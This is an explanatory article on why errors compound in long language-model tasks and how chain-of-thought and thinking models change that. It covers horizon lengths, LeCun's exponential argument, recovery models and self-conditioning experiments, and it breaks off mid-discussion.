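# Chain-of-thought reasoning and the compounding of errors in long language-model tasks

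## Long tasks, steps and models that think before answering

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The network takes in all the text so far (the context) and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and runs the network again. A long answer takes thousands of these rounds.

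The model cannot erase a token once it is in the context, and every later token depends on it. If the model writes 57 where it should have written 75, the next addition starts from 57, and the total will be wrong even if the rest of the arithmetic is right. Mistakes also make further mistakes more likely, because the model produces likely continuations, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them. Researchers call this effect self-conditioning. The model can write a correction further down ("wait, that should be 75") and carry on from the right figure, but nothing guarantees that it will.

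If a model gets each step right with probability p and never repairs a mistake, its chance of completing n steps correctly is pⁿ, which falls exponentially as n grows. Yet since late 2024 developers have released thinking models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and these finish far longer tasks than models that answer immediately. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, could not complete four steps of a simple addition task when it had to answer directly. DeepSeek-R1, a thinking model built from the same base network, completed more than 100. It is less clear why the gap is so large, because thinking could help in several ways at once.

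### Steps, turns and horizons

In the adding task, the model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a hundred common five-letter words. It then receives words from the dictionary and has to keep a running total of their values. A step is one unit of work that updates the state of the task. Here the state is the total, and each step consists of looking up one word and adding its value. The values below come from the prompt that Sinha and colleagues used, but the order of the words and the attempt in the last column are invented.

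| Step | Word | Value | Correct total | Attempt with one slip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 | 57 |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 | −7 |
| 4 | cable | −32 | −39 | −30 |
| 5 | alone | 46 | 7 | 16 |
| 6 | adult | 84 | 91 | 100 |
| 7 | fault | −19 | 72 | 81 |
| 8 | brain | −45 | 27 | 36 |
| 9 | blind | 68 | 95 | 104 |
| 10 | could | 25 | 120 | 129 |

The attempt goes wrong at the fourth word, where it adds −23 instead of −32. Every other addition is correct.

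Step accuracy (p) is the probability that a single step is right. Sinha and colleagues score the update alone: whatever the total was before, did the model add the correct value to it? By that measure the attempt gets nine steps out of ten. Task accuracy is much stricter. It is the share of attempts that reach a given length without any mistake, so this attempt counts as a success for tasks of up to three words and as a failure for anything longer. It would still be a failure if a second slip happened to bring the total back to 120. (The wide range of values is there partly to make such lucky cancellations rare.)

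Task accuracy falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon length (H) is the number of steps at which it drops to a stated level, usually 50%. If 52 out of 100 attempts are error-free after nine steps and 47 after ten, the horizon length at 50% is ten steps. A horizon length should be reported with its level, because a model's horizon is shorter at 80% than at 50%. Sinha and colleagues use 50% for tasks that stretch over many messages and 80% for tasks inside a single message.

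A turn is one exchange with the model. The ten words can arrive one per message, which makes ten turns, two per message, which makes five, or all together in one. The number of steps in a turn is its turn complexity (K), and the length of the task is the number of turns times K. Ten turns at K = 1 and one turn at K = 10 contain the same additions but test different things. With ten turns, the model states ten totals, and each enters the context, where a wrong one can cause later errors. With one turn, only the final total counts, so a model that reasons in writing before it answers could slip on the fourth word, fix the mistake and still get full marks. A high step count within one turn is therefore not enough to determine whether the model rarely makes mistakes or fixes them before it answers.

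There is also no one best way to divide up a task. With the total number of steps held fixed, Qwen3 32B (a model from Alibaba) did worse when the task was split into many small turns, while Google's Gemma3 12B did worst at intermediate values of K.

Task length can also be measured by how long a person needs to complete the task. The evaluation group METR popularised the time horizon, which is the task length, in human time, at which a model succeeds half the time. A time horizon can't be converted into a number of steps at a fixed rate, because a person can do ten additions in a minute but can take an afternoon to make a single decision in a software project.

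A task's horizon is also different from a model's context length, which is how many tokens the model can take in at once. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, complain that the literature conflates the two. Keeping a running total over ten thousand words is a very long task, but the only past result needed at each step is the current total. They also separate the model from its harness, the surrounding software that runs tools, stores notes and retries after failures. A better harness lets the same model finish longer tasks, and they consider measuring how much each contributes an open problem.

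### Planning and execution

A model can fail a long task because it lacks a correct plan or because it makes a mistake while carrying one out. Sinha and colleagues illustrate the difference with an assistant that books flights. Planning is deciding which steps to take and in what order: check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, apply any discounts, then choose a flight based on cost and travel time. Execution is carrying out those steps for every flight without missing a discount or confusing two airlines.

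The adding task is designed to test execution without planning: the list of words serves as the plan, and the dictionary supplies the knowledge. All but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the main experiment got the first step right almost every time, but with one word per turn and direct answers, even the best of them fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. When the models only had to look up values, or only had to add two numbers, they stayed close to perfect over long runs. Their accuracy fell slowly when they received the numbers directly and had to keep the running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The models seem to have trouble keeping track of a changing state while doing something else.

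Other researchers had seen thinking models collapse on longer versions of simple puzzles and concluded that the models could not really reason. Sinha and colleagues reply that those models followed the correct plan for many steps before they went wrong, so the failure was in execution. That is a reasonable reading of those puzzles, but it is harder to apply to most real work, where the model isn't given a plan, several plans may be correct, and a bad decision halfway through can look just like an execution error. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary for long real-world work but not sufficient.

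### Three ways of answering

A direct answer gives the result without any intermediate text. In the adding task, the prompt forbids any text except the total. Qwen3 8B sometimes broke this rule by writing the sum inside the space for the answer (for example, 39 + 51 = 90), which counted as an error but is a small illustration of how useful intermediate text is.

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) placed a few worked solutions in the prompt, and the model imitated their form. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model replied 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they showed the working, it wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes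 an earlier form of the idea, "scratchpads" for intermediate computation, but chain-of-thought prompting needed no extra training.

Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting helped most on harder problems. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it more than doubled accuracy for the largest GPT and PaLM models, while on single-step problems the gain was tiny or negative. The gain also appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) or more. Having the model print a row of dots in place of the working did not help, and neither did putting the working after the answer, so the gain depended on what the steps said and on their coming first. When Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that ended in a wrong answer, they found that 46% were almost right, but one missing step or a minor slip, such as a calculation error, had carried through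 to the answer.

Thinking models learn to write such chains in training. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the first prominent one, and credited reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) with teaching it to correct its mistakes and change approach when stuck. Four months later *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) published a recipe. For each question the model writes 16 answers. A program compares each final answer with the known solution, or runs the code against tests, and gives a reward for being correct plus one for keeping to the required format. Each answer then gets a score relative to its group:

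A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive score more likely and those with a negative score less likely. Ignoring the format reward, if 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every answer scores 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

This training does not grade the reasoning that leads to the answer. A chain that goes wrong and recovers gets the same reward as one without mistakes, so the model has a reason to learn recovery, which a few tidy worked examples do not give it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version that had only this training, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students. Its answers grew steadily longer during training, with more checking and more attempts at alternative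 solutions, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. DeepSeek-R1 added curated examples and further rounds of training, mostly to make the reasoning readable and the model more useful outside mathematics and code.

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) formally define the difference between short and long chains of thought in *Towards Reasoning Era*. A short chain visits a limited number of points in order and never returns to one. A long chain has a much higher limit, can branch, and can go back to revise an earlier point. They write that short chains cannot correct their logic. This describes the typical prompted chain well enough, but it is too strong a claim about all of them.

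By late 2026, thinking is standard in the strongest models. Claude Fable 5.2 rejects requests to disable it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. OpenAI does not let users set GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning effort to "none", and Google's *Gemini thinking* lists only low, medium and high settings for Gemini 4 Argon. Outside researchers therefore can't compare these models with and without thinking, and have to use older or smaller ones instead.

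### One long chain or many attempts

The computation a model uses to think before answering is called test-time compute. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) divides it into sequential and parallel compute. In sequential compute, later work builds on earlier results, as in one long chain of reasoning. In parallel compute, attempts run independently and a rule, such as a majority vote over the final answers, combines them.

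The o1 results show both. On the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o, a standard model, solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one long chain per problem. Taking a vote among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose from 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. A model can also be made to reason for longer without new training. In budget forcing, the software blocks the marker that would end the reasoning and appends the word "Wait", so the model has to continue. *s1* (2025) used this method to raise a model's score on the same exam from 50% to 57%.

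The distinction matters a good deal for compounding errors because every parallel attempt starts at the first step and risks an error at each step to the end. A vote helps only if the right answer is also the most common one. On the adding task, Sinha and colleagues gave Gemma3 12B as many tokens for voting on direct answers as it would have used for a chain of thought. Voting helped slightly but performed far worse than the chain of thought. They note that voting is much more competitive in mathematics and common-sense reasoning, so the result is partly due to each step of the adding task depending on the last. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports a related limit: once parallel sampling has solved the easy problems, solving each additional problem often takes exponentially more computation.

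A single chain also has to fit in the context, and *s1* found that parallel methods complement long chains partly because they get around that limit. The best mixture for a given kind of work was still unclear in October 2026, when *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) judged that earlier comparisons did not tell a practitioner what to choose. Products also mix the two. For example, Anthropic observed Claude Fable 5.2, at high effort settings in a coding product, starting separate copies of a model to review its own work.

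### Which part of the compounding does thinking remove?

A long chain of thought could make each step more accurate, because the model writes out the lookup and the addition instead of producing the total in one go. It could also keep earlier mistakes from causing new ones, or let the model repair mistakes or drop a failing approach and try another. Any of these would lengthen the horizon, and a step count alone does not show which one is responsible.

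If thinking before answering only raises p, the chance of getting each step right, success still falls exponentially with task length. The fall starts later, but the model will still fail at a long enough task. If the model reliably catches its own errors, the assumption behind the exponential no longer holds, and length alone need not make it fail. Even then, the model may get some steps wrong every time, and checking its own work won't help if the check fails in the same way.

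## The compounding baseline and its three assumptions

The best-known use of the exponential pⁿ is as an argument that language models are a dead end. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, presented it at a debate in March 2023, on a slide that called such models "doomed". A year later LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, drew it as two trees. The large tree contains every possible sequence of tokens and branches at each token. The correct answers form a smaller tree inside it. Each token the model adds has some probability e of leaving the smaller tree, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

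P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

According to the slide, this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Better training can make e smaller, but as long as e is above zero, a long enough answer will almost certainly be wrong. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) give the example of a 1% chance of error per token, which makes the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens more than 86%.

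LeCun's version allows for many correct answers, so a harmless synonym is not an error. Bachmann and Nagarajan's formal version assumes a single correct response, and e is the chance that the next token is wrong when all the earlier ones are right. They trace the worry about compounding errors to older work on imitation learning, where a system learns by copying an expert. In training, a language model always continues from correct text, but when it answers a question it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes.

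LeCun counts tokens, while p is the accuracy of a whole step, so if a step takes m tokens, p = (1 − e)ᵐ. The choice of unit matters a lot for thinking models, because by LeCun's formula every token of written reasoning is another chance to go wrong. At e = 1%, an answer that follows 1,000 tokens of reasoning has a 0.004% chance of being correct. LeCun also pointed out in a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that a model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so it can put more work into a hard question only by writing more tokens. But Wei and colleagues had already found that writing out the working makes large models more accurate on multi-step problems, so either e is extremely small in such text or at least one of the formula's assumptions is false there.

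### From step accuracy to horizon length

The formula also gives the horizon length. Set the success rate after H steps equal to the stated level s and solve for H:

pᴴ = s

H · ln(p) = ln(s)

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy (p) | Horizon at 50% | Horizon at 80% | Horizon at 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

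For p close to 1, ln(p) is almost exactly −(1 − p), and since ln(0.5) is about −0.69, the horizon at 50% is about 0.69/(1 − p). Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the horizon ten times as long. The required success rate matters just as much. A model with a 50% chance of completing 6,931 steps has a 99% chance of completing only about 100.

The same gain in accuracy lengthens the horizon far more when a model is already accurate. Sinha and colleagues show this by differentiating the formula: near p = 1, the horizon grows by about 0.69/(1 − p)² steps per unit of accuracy. Raising accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point adds 0.07 steps at p = 0.9, about 8 steps at p = 0.99, and 347 steps at p = 0.998.

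Sinha and colleagues read LeCun's formula as good news for scaling (training ever larger models on more computation), because each doubling of the horizon takes a smaller gain in step accuracy than the last. Suppose a model has a horizon of one step at 50% success, so that p = 0.5. Doubling its horizon takes a gain of 21 percentage points in step accuracy. The next doubling takes 13 points, and the ones after that take 8, 4 and 2. The tenth doubling, from 512 steps to 1,024, takes less than a tenth of a point. A benchmark of short questions would show progress slowing sharply even as the horizon kept doubling. Sinha and colleagues suggest that something like this explains METR's finding that the time horizon of leading models was doubling every seven months, although the match can only be loose because METR measures tasks in human time.

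Sinha and colleagues agree with LeCun on the algebra, but he holds e fixed and lengthens the answer, while they hold the success rate fixed and improve p. Any model with a constant error rate eventually fails, but a user with a 500-step task only needs a model whose horizon is comfortably longer than 500 steps. Raising p by the next tenth of a point might be harder than gaining the first 21 points, and the formula doesn't measure that difficulty.

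*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions behind the compounding baseline: errors are constant, they are independent, and the model cannot recover from them.

### Constant errors

Some tokens are much harder to get right than others. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide text into a few key tokens, which depend on distant context or on facts, and the rest, which grammar and nearby words largely determine. With k key tokens out of n, they write the chance of a correct text as

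P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key is the large error rate on key tokens and e_non is the small one on the others, which they expect to shrink towards zero as context builds up. They cite a measurement in which about 9% of the tokens in natural text were key in this sense.

Concentrating the risk in a few key tokens barely changes the chance of success on its own. A text of 1,000 tokens with 20 key tokens, each with a 5% chance of error, and no risk elsewhere comes out right 36% of the time. Spreading the same risk evenly, at 0.1% per token, gives 37%. If the text grows to 2,000 tokens and the key tokens double to 40, success drops to 13%, but if there are still only 20, it stays at 36%. The objection therefore depends on the number of key tokens, k, growing more slowly than the length of the text, n. If k grows like the logarithm of n, success falls as a power of n,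 which is much slower than exponential decline. If k grows like the square root of n, the rate of decline is between those two. If k stops growing, success no longer depends on length.

Arbuzov and colleagues give some reasons to expect k to grow slowly, such as that even a book-length argument involves a limited number of critical decisions. But they call this a hypothesis, and say that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. If k were a steady 9% of n, that would not help their argument, because k would grow in proportion to n and the exponential would return with a different rate. On the adding task, every word has to go into the total, so every step is equally critical.

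Bachmann and Nagarajan give a clear case where the objection holds. Their task is to find a path through a star-shaped graph, from the centre to a goal at the end of one arm. Only the first step is hard, because it requires working out which arm ends at the goal, while every later node has only one edge leading onwards. Small models trained on correct paths learned to follow an arm but never learned to choose the right one. A model that can only guess among five arms will be right a fifth of the time, however long the arms are. The error rate here is far from constant and success doesn't fall exponentially with path length, but the model still can't do the task.

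Error rates can also rise over a task. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, per-turn accuracy fell as the number of turns grew, so the constant-error formula overestimates how often those models would complete long tasks.

### Independent errors

LeCun has conceded that the independence assumption is doubtful. In the 2024 interview he called it "a very strong assumption". When he showed the slide again at New York University in September 2025, it included the words "assuming independence of errors", as the trade outlet PPC Land reported, but its conclusion had not changed.

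The concession weakens his argument less than it might seem to. Whether or not the steps are independent, the chance of getting n steps right equals the chance of getting step 1 right, times the chance of getting step 2 right given that step 1 was right, and so on. If each factor is p, the product is pⁿ. Bachmann and Nagarajan define their error rate as the rate after correct text, so their version of the argument doesn't need independence.

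It follows that mistakes which cause further mistakes do not, by themselves, lower the chance of a perfect run. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) includes a simple model of such contagion. If a step has error rate q on a clean record, and c measures how strongly earlier errors raise the risk, the error rate at step t is about

q · (1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

With q = 1% and c = 0.05 (numbers chosen for illustration, since the paper doesn't fit the model to data), the error rate reaches 11% by step 50. This is an average over all runs, including those that already contain mistakes. If a run has no mistakes so far, nothing has raised its error rate, and its next step still fails 1% of the time.

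Independence does matter when measuring p. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a 100-step task and commits 100 mistakes in total, so that its step accuracy is 99%. If the mistakes fall at random, about 37 attempts will be perfect, as the formula predicts. If they all fall in 10 attempts, the other 90 will be perfect. Sinha and colleagues' step accuracy counts every update, including updates after an earlier mistake. With p measured this way, a model whose mistakes cluster can succeed more often than pⁿ predicts without ever correcting a mistake. Arbuzov and colleagues expect real errors to cluster like this because one wrong key token commits the model to a wrong idea, and the text that follows is fluent and consistent with that idea.

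### Errors that the model cannot undo

In LeCun's picture of two trees, this assumption is true by definition, because no continuation leads back once a sequence has left the tree of correct answers. But whether a sequence has left depends on how the answer is graded. For example, a model might write "12 × 13 = 146. Wait, that should be 156." This sequence left the tree at 146 if every line has to be right, but it never left if only the final answer counts, because the model could still reach a correct answer.

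*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) compares the model's output with a reference text of the same length and accepts the output if the distance between them is small enough. It explicitly makes the pessimistic assumption that adding tokens never brings the two closer, so a later token can't undo an earlier error. This is fair for a text that has to match a reference, but not for a mathematics problem where the grader looks only at the result.

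In the 2024 interview, Lex Fridman asked LeCun whether a model might be pulled back towards the truth, since true statements should be common in its training data. LeCun said no. He argued that developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but the rest are so varied that no training set will cover them, and the model can produce nonsense when answering them. This is a good reason to think that e will stay well above zero on unfamiliar questions, but it has little to do with whether a model can notice a mistake and go back.

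The obvious counterexample is a chain of thought that goes wrong and then corrects itself. Arbuzov and colleagues credit this point to the writer Gwern, who made it in 2023: if the probability of error can go down partway through a text, it does not simply accumulate with length. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue along similar lines that compounding shows only a failure to carry out a plan. If the model is usually right about the next token, a program around it could check for errors, back up and try again. (On the star graph this wouldn't help, because the model's choice of arm is no better than chance to begin with.)

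### A model with two states

Miranda proposes replacing the third assumption with a simple process. At each step the model is either on track or off track. From on track it goes off with probability e, and from off track it returns with probability r. If aₙ is the chance of being on track after n steps, then

aₙ = (1 − e) · aₙ₋₁ + r · (1 − aₙ₋₁)

The first term covers runs that were on track and stayed there, and the second covers runs that were off track and came back. Over time aₙ settles where the two flows balance, at

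a = r / (r + e)

For e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, that is 0.2/0.21, or about 95%. The distance from this level shrinks by a factor of 1 − e − r = 0.79 at each step, so the chance of being on track settles there within about 20 steps. The table gives this chance for three values of r, all with e = 0.01.

| Steps | No recovery (r = 0) | r = 0.01 | r = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 96% |
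| 100 | 37% | 57% | 95% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 50% | 95% |

The column for r = 0 is LeCun's formula. Even a recovery rate of 1% per step, at which errors last 100 steps on average, greatly changes the values at 500 steps. In the long run, the values depend on the ratio of r to e.

This model already appeared in *Faith and Fate* (2023), by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, which LeCun's slide recommends for further reading. *Faith and Fate* proves that if a language model returns from a wrong state to a right one with probability at most c, its long-run success rate is at most c/(c + ε), where ε is the error rate. This is Miranda's result in different notation. The paper is pessimistic because it assumes that c is much smaller than ε, with the model recovering only when a second mistake happens to land on the right value. On the adding task, each word has 199 possible values, so a second mistake would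 cancel the first about once in 200 times, and long-run success would be about 0.5%. That seems about right for a model that answers without checking, but it is the wrong estimate for a model that goes back over its work. In that case, the recovery rate r depends on how often the model detects a mistake and how often its repair is correct. The pessimists and the optimists disagree largely about the size of r.

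Miranda offers the two-state model as a hypothesis to test and reports no measured value of r, so the 0.2 above is only illustrative. Miranda suggests fitting both curves to the success rates of a model paired with a strict checker, such as the proof language Lean, which accepts or rejects each step. If the recovery curve fits better, then (1 − e)ⁿ is algebraically correct but describes a different system from the one tested.

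The model also makes some optimistic assumptions. It gives every error the same chance of repair, whether the error was made one step ago or three hundred, and it assumes that checking never turns a right answer into a wrong one. Most importantly, it assumes that every error can be repaired. Suppose instead that 5% of errors are permanent, perhaps because the language model makes the same mistake each time it checks. With e = 0.01, a permanent error then occurs about once in 2,000 steps, and the chance of success again falls exponentially, with a 50% horizon of roughly 1,400 steps instead of 69. That is a twentyfold improvement, but a higher p would also bring this kind of improvement.

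### When the final state is what counts

The 95% is the chance that the model is on track at the end. It applies to tasks where only the final state matters, such as a program that has to pass its tests, a proof that has to be valid, or a total that the model reports once after working through a list. In these tasks, the model can fix a mistake and lose only time.

It does not apply when every step has to be right. An agent that sends a payment to the wrong account can't fix this by making the next payment correctly. For such tasks the chance of success over 500 steps is 0.7% at e = 0.01, whatever the value of r, because a single mistake is enough to fail. The same model can therefore score 95% or 0.7%, depending on how the task is graded. Most real work combines long stretches of drafts that can be revised with a few actions that can't be undone.

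Sinha and colleagues grade the adding task strictly when the words arrive over many turns. This gives no credit for self-correction, which they list as a limitation. When all the words arrive in one turn, they grade only the final total.

A model can reach the right final answer through wrong steps. In *Faith and Fate*'s tests on multiplying four-digit by two-digit numbers, 82% of the correct final answers came from working that contained at least one error. Dziri and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had memorised results, so a correct answer after a mistake doesn't prove that the model noticed the mistake.

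### Below, at and above the baseline

A model's compounding baseline for a task of n steps is pⁿ, where p is the model's accuracy on a single step when the earlier steps contain no errors. This accuracy is measured with the model working in the same way, and graded in the same way, as in the long task.

A model falls below its baseline when its success rate is lower than pⁿ, which means its later steps are less accurate than its early ones. A long context can cause this even if the model has made no mistakes. Self-conditioning can also cause it if the grading allows the model to continue after a mistake. A change that removes this extra decline brings the success rate back to pⁿ, which still falls exponentially as n grows. Recovering the baseline in this way is different from recovering from an error.

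A model exceeds its baseline only when it succeeds more often than its own step accuracy p implies. A longer horizon than another model's doesn't show this. DeepSeek-R1 got much further than DeepSeek-V3 on the adding task, but the gap could in principle come entirely from a higher p. A constant p of 0.998 is enough to complete 100 steps about 80% of the time without recovering from any errors.

It is often impossible to observe p within a single turn, because the model doesn't list its steps one by one. The baseline can still be tested by comparing success rates at two task lengths. If a model completes 10-step tasks 95% of the time, the baseline predicts that it will complete 100-step tasks 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the time.

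A model can exceed the baseline without repairing its errors. Suppose half the problems in a benchmark are easy, with p = 0.999, and half are hard, with p = 0.98. The average step accuracy is 0.9895, which predicts 12% success at 200 steps. Even if the model never recovers from a mistake, its actual success rate is 42%, because it still solves most of the easy problems at that length, though almost none of the hard ones. To show that recovery explains a result above the baseline, a researcher would have to compare tasks of equal difficulty, and preferably also find the mistakes and their repairs in the model's reasoning.

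## Why mistakes breed mistakes, and what thinking changes

In the adding task, models become less accurate as they go, whereas the baseline pⁿ assumes that step accuracy stays constant. Sinha and colleagues ran the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models through 100 versions of the task, each with new values for the words. Even the best of them, Qwen3 32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. With a constant step accuracy of 99%, it would not have fallen that low until turn 69.

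However, the model's almost perfect accuracy on the first step is a bad guide to p. The total starts at zero, so the model only has to look up a value and repeat it. From the second step on, it has to look up a value, find the last total and add the two, and these models have trouble combining those operations. Even if accuracy on the later steps stayed constant at about 95.5%, half the runs would contain a mistake by turn 15, so the early collapse doesn't show that the model gets worse as it goes on.

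The accuracy of individual turns kept falling during the runs, and even models that did very well over 100 turns became less accurate when the task continued. The same trends appeared at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token, so unlucky sampling doesn't explain them.

As a run goes on, the context gets longer and accumulates the model's own mistakes. Either change could lower accuracy, and in a normal run the two happen together.

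### Planting mistakes in the history

To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. The context is equally long in every version, so any difference in accuracy comes from the mistakes.

Even when every earlier answer was right, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level. This drop is the effect of length, and it was smaller in larger models. Three standard models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were close to perfect at turn 100 if their history had no mistakes. But accuracy fell as the share of planted mistakes rose, even for these three models. Scaling largely removed the effect of length, at least up to 100 turns, but did not reduce self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues even describe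 self-conditioning as growing with model size.

Self-conditioning means that the model makes new mistakes, in lookups or additions that it would otherwise get right. Passing along a wrong total doesn't count as a new mistake, because the scoring treats a step as correct if the model adds the right value to that total.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows that a model can carry a mistake forward without making new ones. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed a long list of records and began each answer with a count of the records so far. Partway through, Serval changed the count in the model's last answer to be 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. Because each increment was still correct, it would score perfectly on step accuracy but fail on task accuracy.

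Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt. A few correct examples make correct answers more likely, and a history of wrong answers acts as a set of incorrect examples. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns, which would explain why size doesn't help. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies small models that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. It points to a related 2022 finding by Xu and colleagues that the more often a sentence appears in the context, the more likely a model is to write it again.

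Self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3 32B fell below 50% so early, because a perfect run contains no mistakes to imitate. Eliminating it would not change this strict horizon. Self-conditioning matters for work that continues after a mistake, which is most of what people give to agents, because a mistake followed by nine more is much harder to repair than a single mistake.

### How general is the effect?

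Several experiments from 2026 find that a model's own history can lower its accuracy on other tasks, though few of them isolate the effect of mistakes as cleanly. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested three standard models on tracking budgets, stocks and similar quantities over 100 turns of constant difficulty. With the full conversation in context, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns. Replacing the conversation with a correct summary of the current state kept accuracy 52 to 59 percentage points higher. But the summary is also shorter than the conversation, contains none of the model's replies and supplies the right state, so, as Şenol points out, the comparison tests a remedy and does not identify the cause of the decline. Scoring also depends on the exact answer, so one wrong figure carried forward can make later answers count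 as wrong too.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that about 14% of GPT-5.2's replies in real conversations carried over something harmful from an earlier reply, such as a false fact or code that no longer fitted. When they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the problem disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. This is weaker evidence against a length effect than it sounds, because a false fact can't carry over from a history that doesn't contain it. Their test on school word problems, with the details revealed over several turns, is more informative. Accuracy partly recovered when they left out the model's earlier replies.

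*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models on controllers' dialogue, with either the model's own earlier replies or the real controller's in the context. Under light prompts, the two conditions were indistinguishable by one measure of similarity to the real transcript. Under an over-specified prompt, the models with their own replies in the context got worse within ten turns and never recovered. Self-conditioning may therefore need a trigger, such as a prompt that makes early mistakes likely.

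Long runs can also go wrong in other ways. Serval's model made no counting errors in 8,000 undisturbed steps, but a block of irrelevant text before each message made the count fail in 20 of 20 runs. Its errors in recognising repeated records rose late in the run, even among steps with no earlier mistake of any kind. The result for those steps rests on five late errors on each of two machines, so it is only suggestive.

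### What changes when the model thinks

With thinking turned on, the Qwen3 models stopped self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same no matter what share of the earlier answers were planted mistakes, even when all of them were.

Prompted chain of thought didn't have this effect. Sinha and colleagues gave Gemma3 models a history of written-out steps with planted mistakes, and accuracy still fell as the mistakes increased. This test is harder to interpret than the others. Changing only the final answers would have left correct working above wrong results, so a program had to generate flawed working to match. The old chains also had to stay in the context, because the models stopped writing out their steps when they no longer saw earlier examples of themselves doing it. (That is itself a kind of self-conditioning, on format.)

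Sinha and colleagues propose two reasons why thinking models are different. First, reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the task right, which may weaken its habit of producing the most likely continuation. Second, the software deletes the reasoning of earlier turns from a thinking model's context, so the model may work on each new turn more independently.

Neither explanation is enough on its own. Qwen3 has the same weights whether thinking is on or off. If reinforcement learning had removed the habit from the weights, the model should resist its old mistakes in both modes, but it self-conditions with thinking off. If the training has an effect, it must work through the reasoning that the model writes. Deleting a thinking model's old reasoning leaves a list of bare answers in its context, but a standard model that answers directly has the same kind of list, and in this test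 both lists are wrong. Deletion could therefore help explain why thinking models do better than models with a prompted chain of thought, which keep their old chains, but not why they do better than models that answer directly.

That leaves the fresh reasoning on the current turn. When Sinha and colleagues read the Qwen3 models' reasoning, they found that it didn't refer back to earlier answers. A model can get a running total only by updating the last stated total or by adding up all the words again from the beginning. If it ignores its earlier answers, it has to do the second. Earlier wrong totals then wouldn't affect it, but it would have to redo the whole task on every turn. This fits their observation that Qwen3 32B used more tokens when they split the same number of steps into more turns.

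It fits less well with the scoring. A total added up from the beginning would be right, but it wouldn't equal the previous wrong total plus the new value, so the step-accuracy rule should count it as a mistake. Either the test accepted the true total, or the models used their earlier answers more than their written reasoning suggests.

The best evidence on fresh reasoning comes from a different task. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had an agent move files between folders without touching any locked file. The agent was occasionally told that a file's lock had changed, but not whether the file was now locked. It could always work this out, because the starting state and every later event stayed in the context. Mouseli and Moayedi separately varied whether the agent reasoned before each command and whether its earlier reasoning stayed in the context.

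| Qwen3-8B | Share of attempted moves or deletions aimed at a locked file |
| --- | --- |
| No reasoning | 22.8% |
| Reasons each turn (three conditions, with old reasoning deleted or kept) | 1.4–2.3% |

Nearly all the benefit came from reasoning at the moment of action. Also keeping the old reasoning lowered the rate by only half a percentage point, which could be chance. Qwen3.5-9B showed the same order, with 15.2% against 3.4–4.8%. The content of the reasoning mattered too. A row of dots of the same length didn't reproduce the benefit and, surprisingly, neither did an accurate table of which files were locked.

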